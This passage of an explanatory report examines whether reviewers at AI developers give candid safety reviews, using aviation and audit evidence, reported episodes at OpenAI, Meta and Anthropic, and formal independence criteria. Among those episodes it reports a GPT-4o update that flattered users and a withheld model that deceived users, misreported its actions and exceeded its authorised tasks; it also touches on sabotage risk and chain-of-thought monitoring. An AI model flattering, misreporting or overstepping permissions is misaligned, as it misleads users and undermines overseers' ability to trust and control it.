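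Still, the survey measured how employees felt, not what they approved. A representative could feel heavy pressure without giving way to it, or feel none because they had come to share the company's view. The figures don't show whether the people under pressure worked on MCAS, or how many would have given the same answer at a manufacturer with a better safety record. The 39% might also be too low if some respondents doubted that their answers were confidential and were afraid to report pressure.

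Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) summarised a House committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". If so, a representative might reasonably have expected little from taking a concern to the regulator, even if she were fully protected from her employer. Claims Journal (2020) reported that after the crashes, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on members of the certification unit.

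In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager who helped to run the Boeing factory that assembled the 737 MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme. He warned that exhausted workers under schedule pressure were bypassing established procedures, and recommended a temporary halt to production. It took him more than five weeks to get a meeting. When he said at the meeting that the military would stop in such circumstances, the programme head replied, by Pierson's account, that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Production continued, and Pierson retired in August.

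The House investigators' account of Pierson shows that a frank warning can fail for reasons unrelated to the person giving it. He could only advise, and the person who could have stopped production was also responsible for keeping it going. His story doesn't explain why Boeing's representatives kept their concerns inside the company, because he wasn't a certifier and knew nothing about the flaw in MCAS.

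Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which investigated an aircraft model that had already crashed twice. Boeing's representatives presumably worked under similar conditions on models that have flown safely for years, and without comparing the two, nobody can tell how much the conflict of interest raised the risk. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee accepted that this might be true, but concluded that a system in which such an aircraft could comply needed repair.

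### Colleagues on a salary

None of these checkers was in quite the same position as an employee who reviews a colleague's AI model. Some of the differences make the evidence seem too pessimistic when applied to AI developers, and others make it seem too optimistic.

| Checker | Main tie | Important difference from a review between salaried colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditors in Gujarat | The plant chooses and pays them | An author team doesn't pay its reviewer, but it may help to choose her |
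| Auditors of suppliers' factories | Earlier visits, and sometimes the supplier's money | Colleagues may deal with each other every week |
| Spanish promotion committees | Long acquaintance with a candidate | A reviewer may also need the author's help later |
| NIH grant reviewers | Closeness to the applicant's field | The reviewer passes or fails one model instead of comparing many projects |
| QinetiQ | A valuable customer | The reviewer has a job and career to protect, but no contract to win |
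| Boeing's authorised representatives | Their employer makes the aircraft | They formally represent an outside regulator, which most internal reviewers don't |

On paper, an AI reviewer already has part of what the Gujarat experiment introduced, because the company pays her a salary that doesn't depend on passing a particular model. That should protect her from the crudest pressure. It may not do much more by itself, since Duflo and colleagues thought higher pay would have changed little without checks on the auditors' work. Few reviewers at AI developers can expect the kind of check used in Gujarat, where an independent team repeated a random fifth of the audits.

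A salaried reviewer also depends on a single employer, and if she falls out with it she has to find a new job. A Gujarat auditor who lost one plant as a client could look for another, and in separate work Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that audit firms with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Boeing's representatives are a closer comparison in this respect, although the evidence about them is weaker.

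The Gujarat researchers could also measure whether a plant had exceeded a legal limit. A reviewer who decides whether a monitoring program is "adequate" has no such limit or measurement, so a second reviewer who disagrees can't prove that the first one held back criticism.

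## What is known about how safety reviews at AI developers have worked in practice?

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures reciprocity between reviewers inside an AI developer, or found an equivalent of the remeasured chimneys in Gujarat or the lottery for Spanish promotion committees. The public evidence consists of staff interviews, court testimony, leaks to journalists, and companies' explanations after a decision had gone wrong. In most of the known episodes, haste, weak tests or pressure from senior managers explains what happened at least as well as ties between colleagues do.

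### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

The earliest evidence comes from "responsible AI" staff, who mostly look for harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who did such work at 19 organisations. Many said their employers acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity. The work often fell to people who did it on top of their ordinary jobs and got little credit for it in performance reviews.

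For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers who were trying to establish ethical practices at their companies. Product teams cared most about launching on time, and managers rewarded measurable results, which put ethical concerns at a disadvantage. Companies also reorganised so often that these workers kept losing contacts they had spent months building. Workers who raised concerns took a considerable personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

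These accounts fit the idea that reviewers who need a product manager's goodwill even to get a meeting will be careful not to annoy the product team. But neither study compared what people thought of a product with what they wrote about it, so neither shows that they softened their criticism. Both studies also predate the leading developers' safety frameworks, and a reviewer whose approval the rules require may be harder to ignore.

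Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the 2021 study and once led an ethics team at Twitter, thinks a team's effectiveness depends on its place in the company. Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety* reported that her team was an engineering unit within the core product. She dislikes separate policy or research groups, whose members "have to be invited to the product table".

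Chowdhury's account complicates the case for making reviewers structurally independent. A reviewer inside the product group hears about plans early, but she also answers to the people whose plans she reviews. Chowdhury is describing a team she led, and she naturally thinks well of it. The team's position didn't protect it for long, as the company dissolved it after Elon Musk bought Twitter.

### Approvals that the Deployment Safety Board hadn't given

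OpenAI and its investor Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Roose (2024), in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, reported that Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the tests afterwards.

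Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the same episode in *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. She reportedly said that the model posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set good precedents before the technology became more powerful. This account comes from diyhaven858.wasmer.app's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, which is a weak source because it is an anonymous repost of a TechCrunch article.

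Microsoft went ahead in this case without waiting for a review, so no reviewer softened a criticism. The most likely cause is haste or poor coordination between Microsoft and OpenAI. The way OpenAI's board learned of the lapse has more to do with candour. *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Hagey, 2025) reports that the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a long board meeting. Neither Altman, the chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, the company's president, had mentioned it in the meeting.

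Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that winter that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

The best-documented dispute is about whether a later OpenAI model needed to go before the safety board. In sworn video testimony shown in court in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the company's legal department had decided the new model didn't need to. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth. Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) adds that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief lawyer,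 and found that his account didn't match Altman's.

Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that Molo put this to Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, who said a board could not accept such conduct. But Schizer was giving an opinion on facts Molo had asked him to assume. Murati's reported testimony shows that she thought Altman had misrepresented the legal advice, which doesn't establish that the model skipped its review.

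Several of these people had reasons to present events in a particular way. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Altman told the court that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Murati now runs another competitor, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board to justify removing him. That makes it harder to dismiss her testimony as revenge.

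If Murati is right, hierarchy explains this case better than friendship or reciprocity. She says the chief executive told her that the model didn't have to go to the reviewers, who can't review a model they never receive. Murati was senior enough to call the chief lawyer and compare his account with the chief executive's. An engineer would probably have taken the chief executive's word for it.

### One week to test GPT-4o

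Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, its staff had to run the tests for catastrophic risks that its new Preparedness Framework required. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* that the staff had about a week for these tests because the company's leaders had already chosen a launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before the tests began.

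Some employees told the reporters that the process had failed. A member of the Preparedness team said the team had completed the tests, but that squeezing them into so little time wasn't the best way to do it. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. OpenAI later rated the model's overall risk as medium. No catastrophe followed, but this doesn't show that the testing was good enough, because a harmless model wouldn't have caused one even if the testing was poor.

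The main cause seems to be haste, which management imposed. A reviewer with no ties to anyone at OpenAI would have had the same week to test. A fixed launch date can also make existing ties matter more. If a tester gets a worrying result on the fifth day and needs another week to check whether it is real, she has to ask her colleagues to postpone a launch they are already preparing to celebrate. A month earlier, she would only have had to ask for another experiment.

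Jan Leike, who had co-led a team preparing for the dangers of much more advanced AI, left OpenAI days after the launch. He complained publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that they didn't yet know when future models would reach their safety bar, and that it was fine if this delayed releases (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

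Leike's complaint about a shortage of computing power is the clearest public example of a safety team at an AI developer depending on others in the company for resources. His team did research and wasn't the formal reviewer of GPT-4o, so the shortage doesn't explain that review. But it suggests that reviewers who have to ask for computing time to run their own tests could face the same problem. Depending on others for resources didn't stop Leike from complaining publicly, at least after he left.

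Two months later, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning. *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, cites a statement from OpenAI that he would still work on core AI safety. There is no public evidence that the company moved him because of anything he had said in a review. Still, his successor could see that the company could reassign the head of its catastrophic-risk testing at short notice and without explanation.

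### Testers who thought the model felt wrong

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers had reservations about it. The update made the model so agreeable that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where sycophancy means a model's tendency to flatter and agree. Before the launch, the company ran automated tests, let a small group of users try the new version, and asked experienced staff to talk to the model and judge its behaviour. The automated tests and user trial went well, but some staff said the model felt slightly off. None of the automated tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results and later admitted that this was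 a mistake.

The testers did raise a doubt. The weak point was a set of tests that didn't measure the fault, combined with a habit of trusting numbers over impressions. The users who tried the model may have liked it partly because it flattered them, in which case the fault improved the test result.

It is harder to know whether the testers understated their concerns. "Slightly off" could accurately describe a vague unease. It could also be what a tester writes when she thinks a model is unfit for release but can't prove it and knows that everyone else's results are good. OpenAI's account doesn't include what the testers privately thought, so an outsider can't tell which is true.

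OpenAI said it would in future treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements look good. That would give more influence to a tester who felt only vaguely uneasy, and a tester with a strong objection would no longer need measurements to support it.

### Meta's chatbot rules and automated reviews

In *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*, Reuters journalist Horwitz (2025) reported that Meta's internal standards for what its chatbots could say treated romantic conversations with children as acceptable. Horwitz had obtained the standards, which ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, and so had its chief ethicist.

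Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the examples were wrong and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. It also acknowledged enforcing its rules inconsistently.

Negative coordination could easily produce such a result if the lawyers looked only for liability and the engineers considered only whether they could train a model to follow the rules. The rules ran to over 200 pages, so some of the people who approved them may never have seen the worst passages. But this explanation works less well for the chief ethicist, whose job was presumably to judge the rules as a whole.

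The reviewers may also have felt pressure from above. In a separate Reuters article that August, Horwitz reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious with chatbots and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Staff who knew this might have hesitated to object to permissive rules, even if they had no friends on the team that wrote them. Without the reviewers' comments, we can't tell whether they missed the passages, accepted them or gave in to pressure.

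NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously examined most new features for risks, including those to privacy and young people. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

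Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human experts for new and complicated questions. The documents showed that it had also considered automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety. Former employees worried that product managers, who are not experts on these risks and have other goals, would treat the questionnaire as a formality.

Automating reviews removes several reasons for reviewers to soften their criticism, such as friendships with the product team or needing its help later. But it also makes the company rely more heavily on what the team says about its own product. A human reviewer may know that a team tends to describe its features optimistically, or hear informally about something the questionnaire left out. The reporting describes a plan and the concerns it raised, but doesn't compare the faults caught by automated and human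 review.

### Anthropic publishes an internal review

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model covertly acts against the interests of the people using or overseeing it. Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4, which was already on sale, to be very low but not negligible. It asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, to review the report, and published the team's review along with one by METR.

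The stress-testing team agreed with the overall level of risk assessed but disputed some of the reasoning and evidence behind it. Anthropic accepted that its arguments needed to improve in later reports. This is one of the few cases in which an AI developer has let outsiders read what one group of employees thought of another group's safety argument.

The result may be a sign of candour, since the team put its doubts in writing and knew that strangers would read them. But the doubts didn't change the conclusion. An honest reviewer may think that an argument has gaps and its conclusion is still right. A reviewer who wants to stay on good terms with the authors would also find this position comfortable, because she can criticise individual steps without holding anything up.

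The stakes were also low. Claude Opus 4 had been available for months, so the review wasn't delaying a launch. The authors had chosen to run a pilot and had asked for criticism, which must have made criticism easier to give. It would be more informative to see how the same reviewers treat a report that an imminent release depends on, and whether they ever reject a conclusion.

### The model that OpenAI held back

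OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026 (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests had found that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform without asking for further instructions.

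Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain also described a trade-off in which the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, but more likely to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. OpenAI therefore gave up an improvement in persistence by holding the model back.

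This decision is evidence that internal reviews can have some effect. It is much weaker evidence that the reviewers were independent, because even a timid reviewer could have reported the test results if they were clear enough.

Holding the model back may also have been easier than usual. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it already had a new product to sell. It was also under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face, and another agent had just bypassed restrictions on its network access, so a further release that went wrong would have been very embarrassing. Without a new product on sale or these recent incidents, the same test results might have led to a longer argument.

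OpenAI has since cited the decision as proof of its good intentions. LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* reported that Tom Duff Gordon, who heads OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and hadn't made enough progress on alignment. His explanation is looser than Jain's and doesn't match it exactly, since a model can refuse harmful requests and still exceed its permissions on harmless ones. He may have been summarising for a committee. Establishing which objection was decisive would require the review file, which OpenAI hasn't published.

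### The dismissal of three safety employees

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had done work that reviewers rely on, though the dispute isn't about the review of a particular model. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they published the following week, Wang had co-led OpenAI's programme for safety cases. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which Balesni also took part.

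Korbak and Balesni also worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, the extent to which people can detect a model's bad behaviour by reading its written reasoning. Korbak had investigated why monitorability had declined in the newest models. A company that relies on such monitoring for its safety case would have a strong interest in the answer, but might find it uncomfortable.

OpenAI first said that the three had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They dispute this and give a separate explanation for each dismissal:

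- Korbak says that he tried to follow the company's rules on outside contacts while OpenAI was still writing them, because the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says that he consulted his managers throughout, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and understood that senior people supported him.
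- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says that she asked for the access to end, that the IT department failed to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

They also deny leaking information to a news site about new types of model that would be harder to monitor. They point out that the article harmed their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

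The dismissed employees addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, because these bodies are responsible for overseeing safety. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to say clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They didn't ask for their jobs back. They warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

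OpenAI's research leaders answered publicly on 9 October, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also said OpenAI would remain very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

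Balesni also wrote on X that someone on his exit call had told him OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He wrote that this implied he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carried an NPR report, said he called the dismissals "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing. None of the three responded to NPR's requests for an interview.

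The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it can't describe without violating its former employees' privacy. Employers also often say little about dismissals, so its silence about the details is only weak evidence against it. Alternatively, the company may have used minor breaches as an excuse to remove people whose work had become inconvenient. Even Balesni's account of his exit call fits either explanation, because a company could object to contacts with outsiders out of real concern about secrets or because it disliked what the outsiders might learn.

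The former employees themselves suggest a third possibility. During the summer, OpenAI needed people to talk freely to outside investigators, and informal habits developed faster than rules did. If managers later applied a stricter standard to the same conduct, each side could sincerely believe that the other had broken an understanding. Unclear procedure would then be more to blame than any wish to punish criticism, though employees who remain might find it just as frightening.

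The three wrote that they could raise concerns and disagree openly until the dismissals, and OpenAI likewise says it welcomed and supported their criticism. The three also mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. This suggests that at least some people at OpenAI felt able to disagree before October, though it doesn't show how frank they were in formal reviews.

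The dismissals' effect on the remaining staff depends on why they think their colleagues were dismissed. A reviewer who sees a one in ten chance that it was for being outspoken might reasonably write a milder comment next time, even though she thinks OpenAI's explanation is probably true. OpenAI's promise to forgive honest mistakes would reassure her more if she knew which conversations with outsiders counted as mistakes. According to Engadget, Wang wrote on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

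Nobody outside OpenAI has measured such a chilling effect. The claim comes from people who had just lost their jobs and were upset about it, though they presumably still had friends at the company who could tell them what was happening there. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI lost a leader of its safety-case programme within days of publishing its guidelines on safety cases.

### What stays out of the public record

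Journalists hear about a review when someone is angry, when a lawsuit forces people to testify or when a product harms users. They rarely hear about a reviewer who found a flaw that the author team fixed within days, or one who let a flaw pass without consequences. The known episodes therefore can't show how often reviews succeed or how often reviewers soften their criticism.

Suppose two developers each carry out 1,000 reviews. Reviewers hold back criticism in 40 of them at the first company and in 400 at the second, where most of the extra cases involve small faults. At each company, ten of the reviews with held-back criticism let through a fault that hurts users, and reporters find out about five. The public sees five scandals at each company, although reviewers at the second hold back criticism ten times as often.

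The record is also weak evidence of which developer has the best reviews. OpenAI appears in most of these episodes, but it is also the company whose former executives had to testify, whose former employees have often spoken to the press, and which published an account of its own mistake with the flattering update. No comparable episodes at xAI or Google DeepMind appear here, which could mean that their reviews work well or that fewer people have talked about them. Campbell, who criticised the test in India, reportedly conceded under questioning that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, though she called this speculative.

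Successes become public selectively too. Outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned a launch and had to explain why it wasn't happening. If the company had quietly dropped the model six months earlier, its reviewers might have received no credit, even though they might have deserved more. A company can also choose which successes to mention to a parliamentary committee.

Quiet concessions, such as a reviewer writing that tests were fine when she thought they were inadequate, are the least likely to become public. She may be the only person who knows, and disclosing it would mean admitting that she was partly to blame, whereas a whistleblower who describes being overruled usually comes across well.

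## What do written rules, interviews and surveys reveal about a reviewer's independence?

Reviewers rarely volunteer that they held back a criticism, so anyone who wants to judge their independence has to examine their position in the company or ask them. Software engineers, government auditors and development banks have written criteria for whether a reviewer is independent enough. They didn't have AI developers in mind, but their criteria are easy to try out on a reviewer at an AI company.

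Ruth, an invented safety researcher, has to review the tests of a new model's monitoring program. She owns shares in the company and reports to the head of research, who also manages the author team. She helped design the tests, and next month she will need the author team's engineers for her own project.

### Three sets of criteria

IEEE (2005), an association of engineers, publishes a standard called IEEE 1012 for checking that software meets its specification and does what its users need. It recognises three kinds of independence:

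- **Technical independence** means that the checkers took no part in developing the system and form their own view of the problem. They should preferably use their own tools too, because a fault in a shared tool could hide the same error from both sides.
- **Managerial independence** means that a separate organisation runs the check. It decides what to test, how and when, and reports its findings without first asking the developers for permission.
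- **Financial independence** means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so that nobody can stop an awkward test by cutting off the money.

NASA uses the same three parameters for independent checks of its software. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe independence as a checking team's freedom to work without interference, and call it the most misunderstood feature of such checks. They also warn that tight deadlines and budgets can lead managers to reduce checks when they should expand them. IEEE accepts that many companies will use their own employees as checkers, but treats this as weaker independence on all three parameters.

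The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, starts from what could go wrong. Under its *Government Auditing Standards*, auditors must identify threats to their independence, judge how serious they are and apply safeguards. If no safeguard is good enough, they should normally decline the audit. GAO lists seven threats:

- **Self-interest:** a financial or other interest could influence the auditor's judgement.
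- **Self-review:** the auditor has to judge something that rests on her own earlier work for the audited body.
- **Bias:** her political, ideological or social convictions could keep her from being objective.
- **Familiarity:** she has a close or long relationship with people at the audited body.
- **Undue influence:** people outside the audit organisation put pressure on her.
- **Management participation:** she has taken on part of management's job at the audited body.
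- **Structural threat:** the audit organisation's place within the government makes it hard to report objectively.

GAO also expects auditors to avoid situations that would make a reasonable, informed outsider doubt them, even if their judgement is in fact unaffected.

The development banks' criteria come from a setting closer to that of an AI company. Banks such as the World Bank have offices where employees evaluate whether the bank's own projects achieved their goals. The Evaluation Cooperation Group, a network of these offices, drew up a template for assessing their independence under four headings.

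Organisational independence is close to what earlier sections called structural independence. The evaluation office should report to the bank's board or its head, sit outside the line management of the projects it evaluates, and have access to the information it needs. Protection from outside interference, in the template, covers who can change the office's findings, cut its funding, or hire and dismiss its staff. Avoidance of conflicts of interest covers evaluators' investments, their earlier roles in a project, and personal or professional relationships that might lead them to soften their findings.

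To judge behavioural independence, the remaining heading, an assessor looks beyond the rules at whether the office has actually issued candid and critical reports, and whether these reached the board without management restricting their content. An office that satisfied every rule but had never issued a critical report would need to explain why, though the reason may be that the projects went well.

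### Applying the criteria to Ruth

| Ruth's situation | IEEE 1012 | GAO's threats | Development banks' template |
|---|---|---|---|
| She owns shares in the company | Missed | Self-interest | Conflict of interest |
| She reports to the head of research, who manages the author team | No managerial independence, and no financial independence if he controls her budget | Structural threat, and possibly undue influence | No organisational independence, and little protection from interference |
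| She helped to design the tests | Weak technical independence | Self-review | Conflict of interest, if her role included making decisions |
| She will need the author team's engineers next month | Mostly missed | Self-interest, if the assessor counts this as an "other interest" | Conflict of interest, if the assessor counts this as a professional relationship |

IEEE's term "financial independence" refers to who controls the budget for the check, so Ruth could own a million dollars' worth of shares and still be financially independent in this sense. GAO's list is the best of the three for finding problems with Ruth herself. GAO also accepts that internal auditors can be independent enough to report to their own organisation, but one condition, which Ruth doesn't meet, is that they work outside the line management of the unit they audit.

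None of the three has a category for a reviewer who will need someone's help later. The broader phrases in GAO's list and the banks' template could cover it, but only if the assessor thinks to ask. A typical disclosure form covers investments and relatives, so Ruth could fill one in honestly without mentioning the engineers.

Suppose the company tries to fix these problems. Ruth sells her shares and moves to a unit with its own budget that reports to the board, and somebody else redesigns the tests. She would satisfy IEEE 1012 and probably pass the other two assessments. But she would still need the engineers next month, which could be enough to keep her quiet.

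Reviewers who go easy on each other are just as hard to detect with these criteria. Two units with separate managers and budgets could review each other's work, fully satisfy IEEE 1012, and still let each other's faults pass for years.

The criteria can also count against a candid reviewer. Ruth might write a scathing review despite all four ties, perhaps because she helped to design the tests and knows better than anyone how little they prove. An assessor who disqualified her for self-review would lose that knowledge, a loss that Li's study of grant reviewers identified. Reading her past reviews, as the banks' template suggests, would be fairer to her, but it would not show whether she had softened her opinion of the work when writing them.

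### How raters score published safety frameworks

Outsiders can't usually assess someone in Ruth's position, because they don't know who she is. But they can read her company's safety framework, and two groups have graded such frameworks in some detail.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Scores on each criterion ran from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and a statement that the company "may" do something earned less than a commitment that it will. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another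 scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers deliberately set a demanding standard, so a low score doesn't mean that a company does almost nothing. They also calculated that a company that copied the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, where the median was only 20%. Many of the missing governance rules therefore already exist at another AI company.

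Internal audit was one of the weakest points. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0%, including OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to independent internal audit. It's unclear whether the auditors examine the risks themselves or only check that staff followed the procedure. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 25%.

OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver both scored 90% on oversight by a board committee. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received the important reports but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

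Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on that criterion. So most frameworks explain how the company will make the decision, but few assign anyone independent to check that it does so properly.

SaferAI's own independence is also open to question, because it helped to write G42's framework, which then came third with 24% and scored 90% for external audit. GAO would presumably call this a self-review threat. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role and publish their reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scores were generous. Some of the scores are out of date, such as those for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

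The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic led with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. No company scored above a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed.

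The index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. It recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It remained unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

For its previous edition, the Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, a developer should assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that the company's risk processes are adequate. The institute found no mention of internal or external audit in Meta's or xAI's frameworks.

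The institute also campaigns for limits on AI development, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company's overall grade therefore depends slightly on whether it shares the institute's policy views.

### Why the scores say little about conduct

Stelling and colleagues rated Meta marginally above Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, while the Future of Life Institute's experts rated Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, whereas the experts also considered evidence such as published research and safety test results, but neither group watched a review take place.

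A company can change its written framework without changing its practice. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the three councils named in version 2.0 with an "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for advice and challenge. The lower score is reasonable because outsiders now know less, but the same councils may still be meeting and arguing as much as before.

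A company can also do less than its written rules promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. They acknowledge that their method can overrate companies that promise a lot and do little, and underrate companies that do more than they publish. The method also gives credit for a process without testing its quality, so a company could earn points for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor who was incompetent or afraid to lose the contract.

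The index also compares whistleblowing policies with what reportedly happened to people who spoke up. Its experts judged that practice didn't match policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, for instance, but the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise their former employer.

Such a comparison still depends on which incidents become public. Some of the experts found little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation either. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire can't fill this gap, because the companies themselves reported how well they protected their staff, and only five of the nine answered. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and that its method may undervalue safety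 culture.

None of this would register what Ruth did. If she decided tonight to delete her strongest objection, her company's score would stay the same.

### Asking about a particular review

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers soften their criticism is to ask them. A general question such as "Do you feel free to raise safety concerns?" isn't much use, because it invites a polite yes and each person has to decide what "free" and "concerns" mean.

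Questions about a particular event work better than general ones. In 1954 the psychologist John Flanagan described the critical incident technique, in which interviewers collect accounts of specific things people did or saw instead of their general opinions. An interviewer using it on a safety review could read the file beforehand, pick out one mild comment, and ask the reviewer what she had thought of the work before she wrote it. She could still lie or misremember, but her answer would be precise enough to compare with earlier drafts and other people's recollections.

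Some AI developers already question their staff about risks. Stelling and colleagues report that NVIDIA interviews engineering teams about early warning signs, and that xAI may survey employees about important future developments in AI. These questions are about the technology, so the answers wouldn't show a company whether its reviewers were withholding concerns.

The following six questions could. The first five are for reviewers and the sixth is for author teams.

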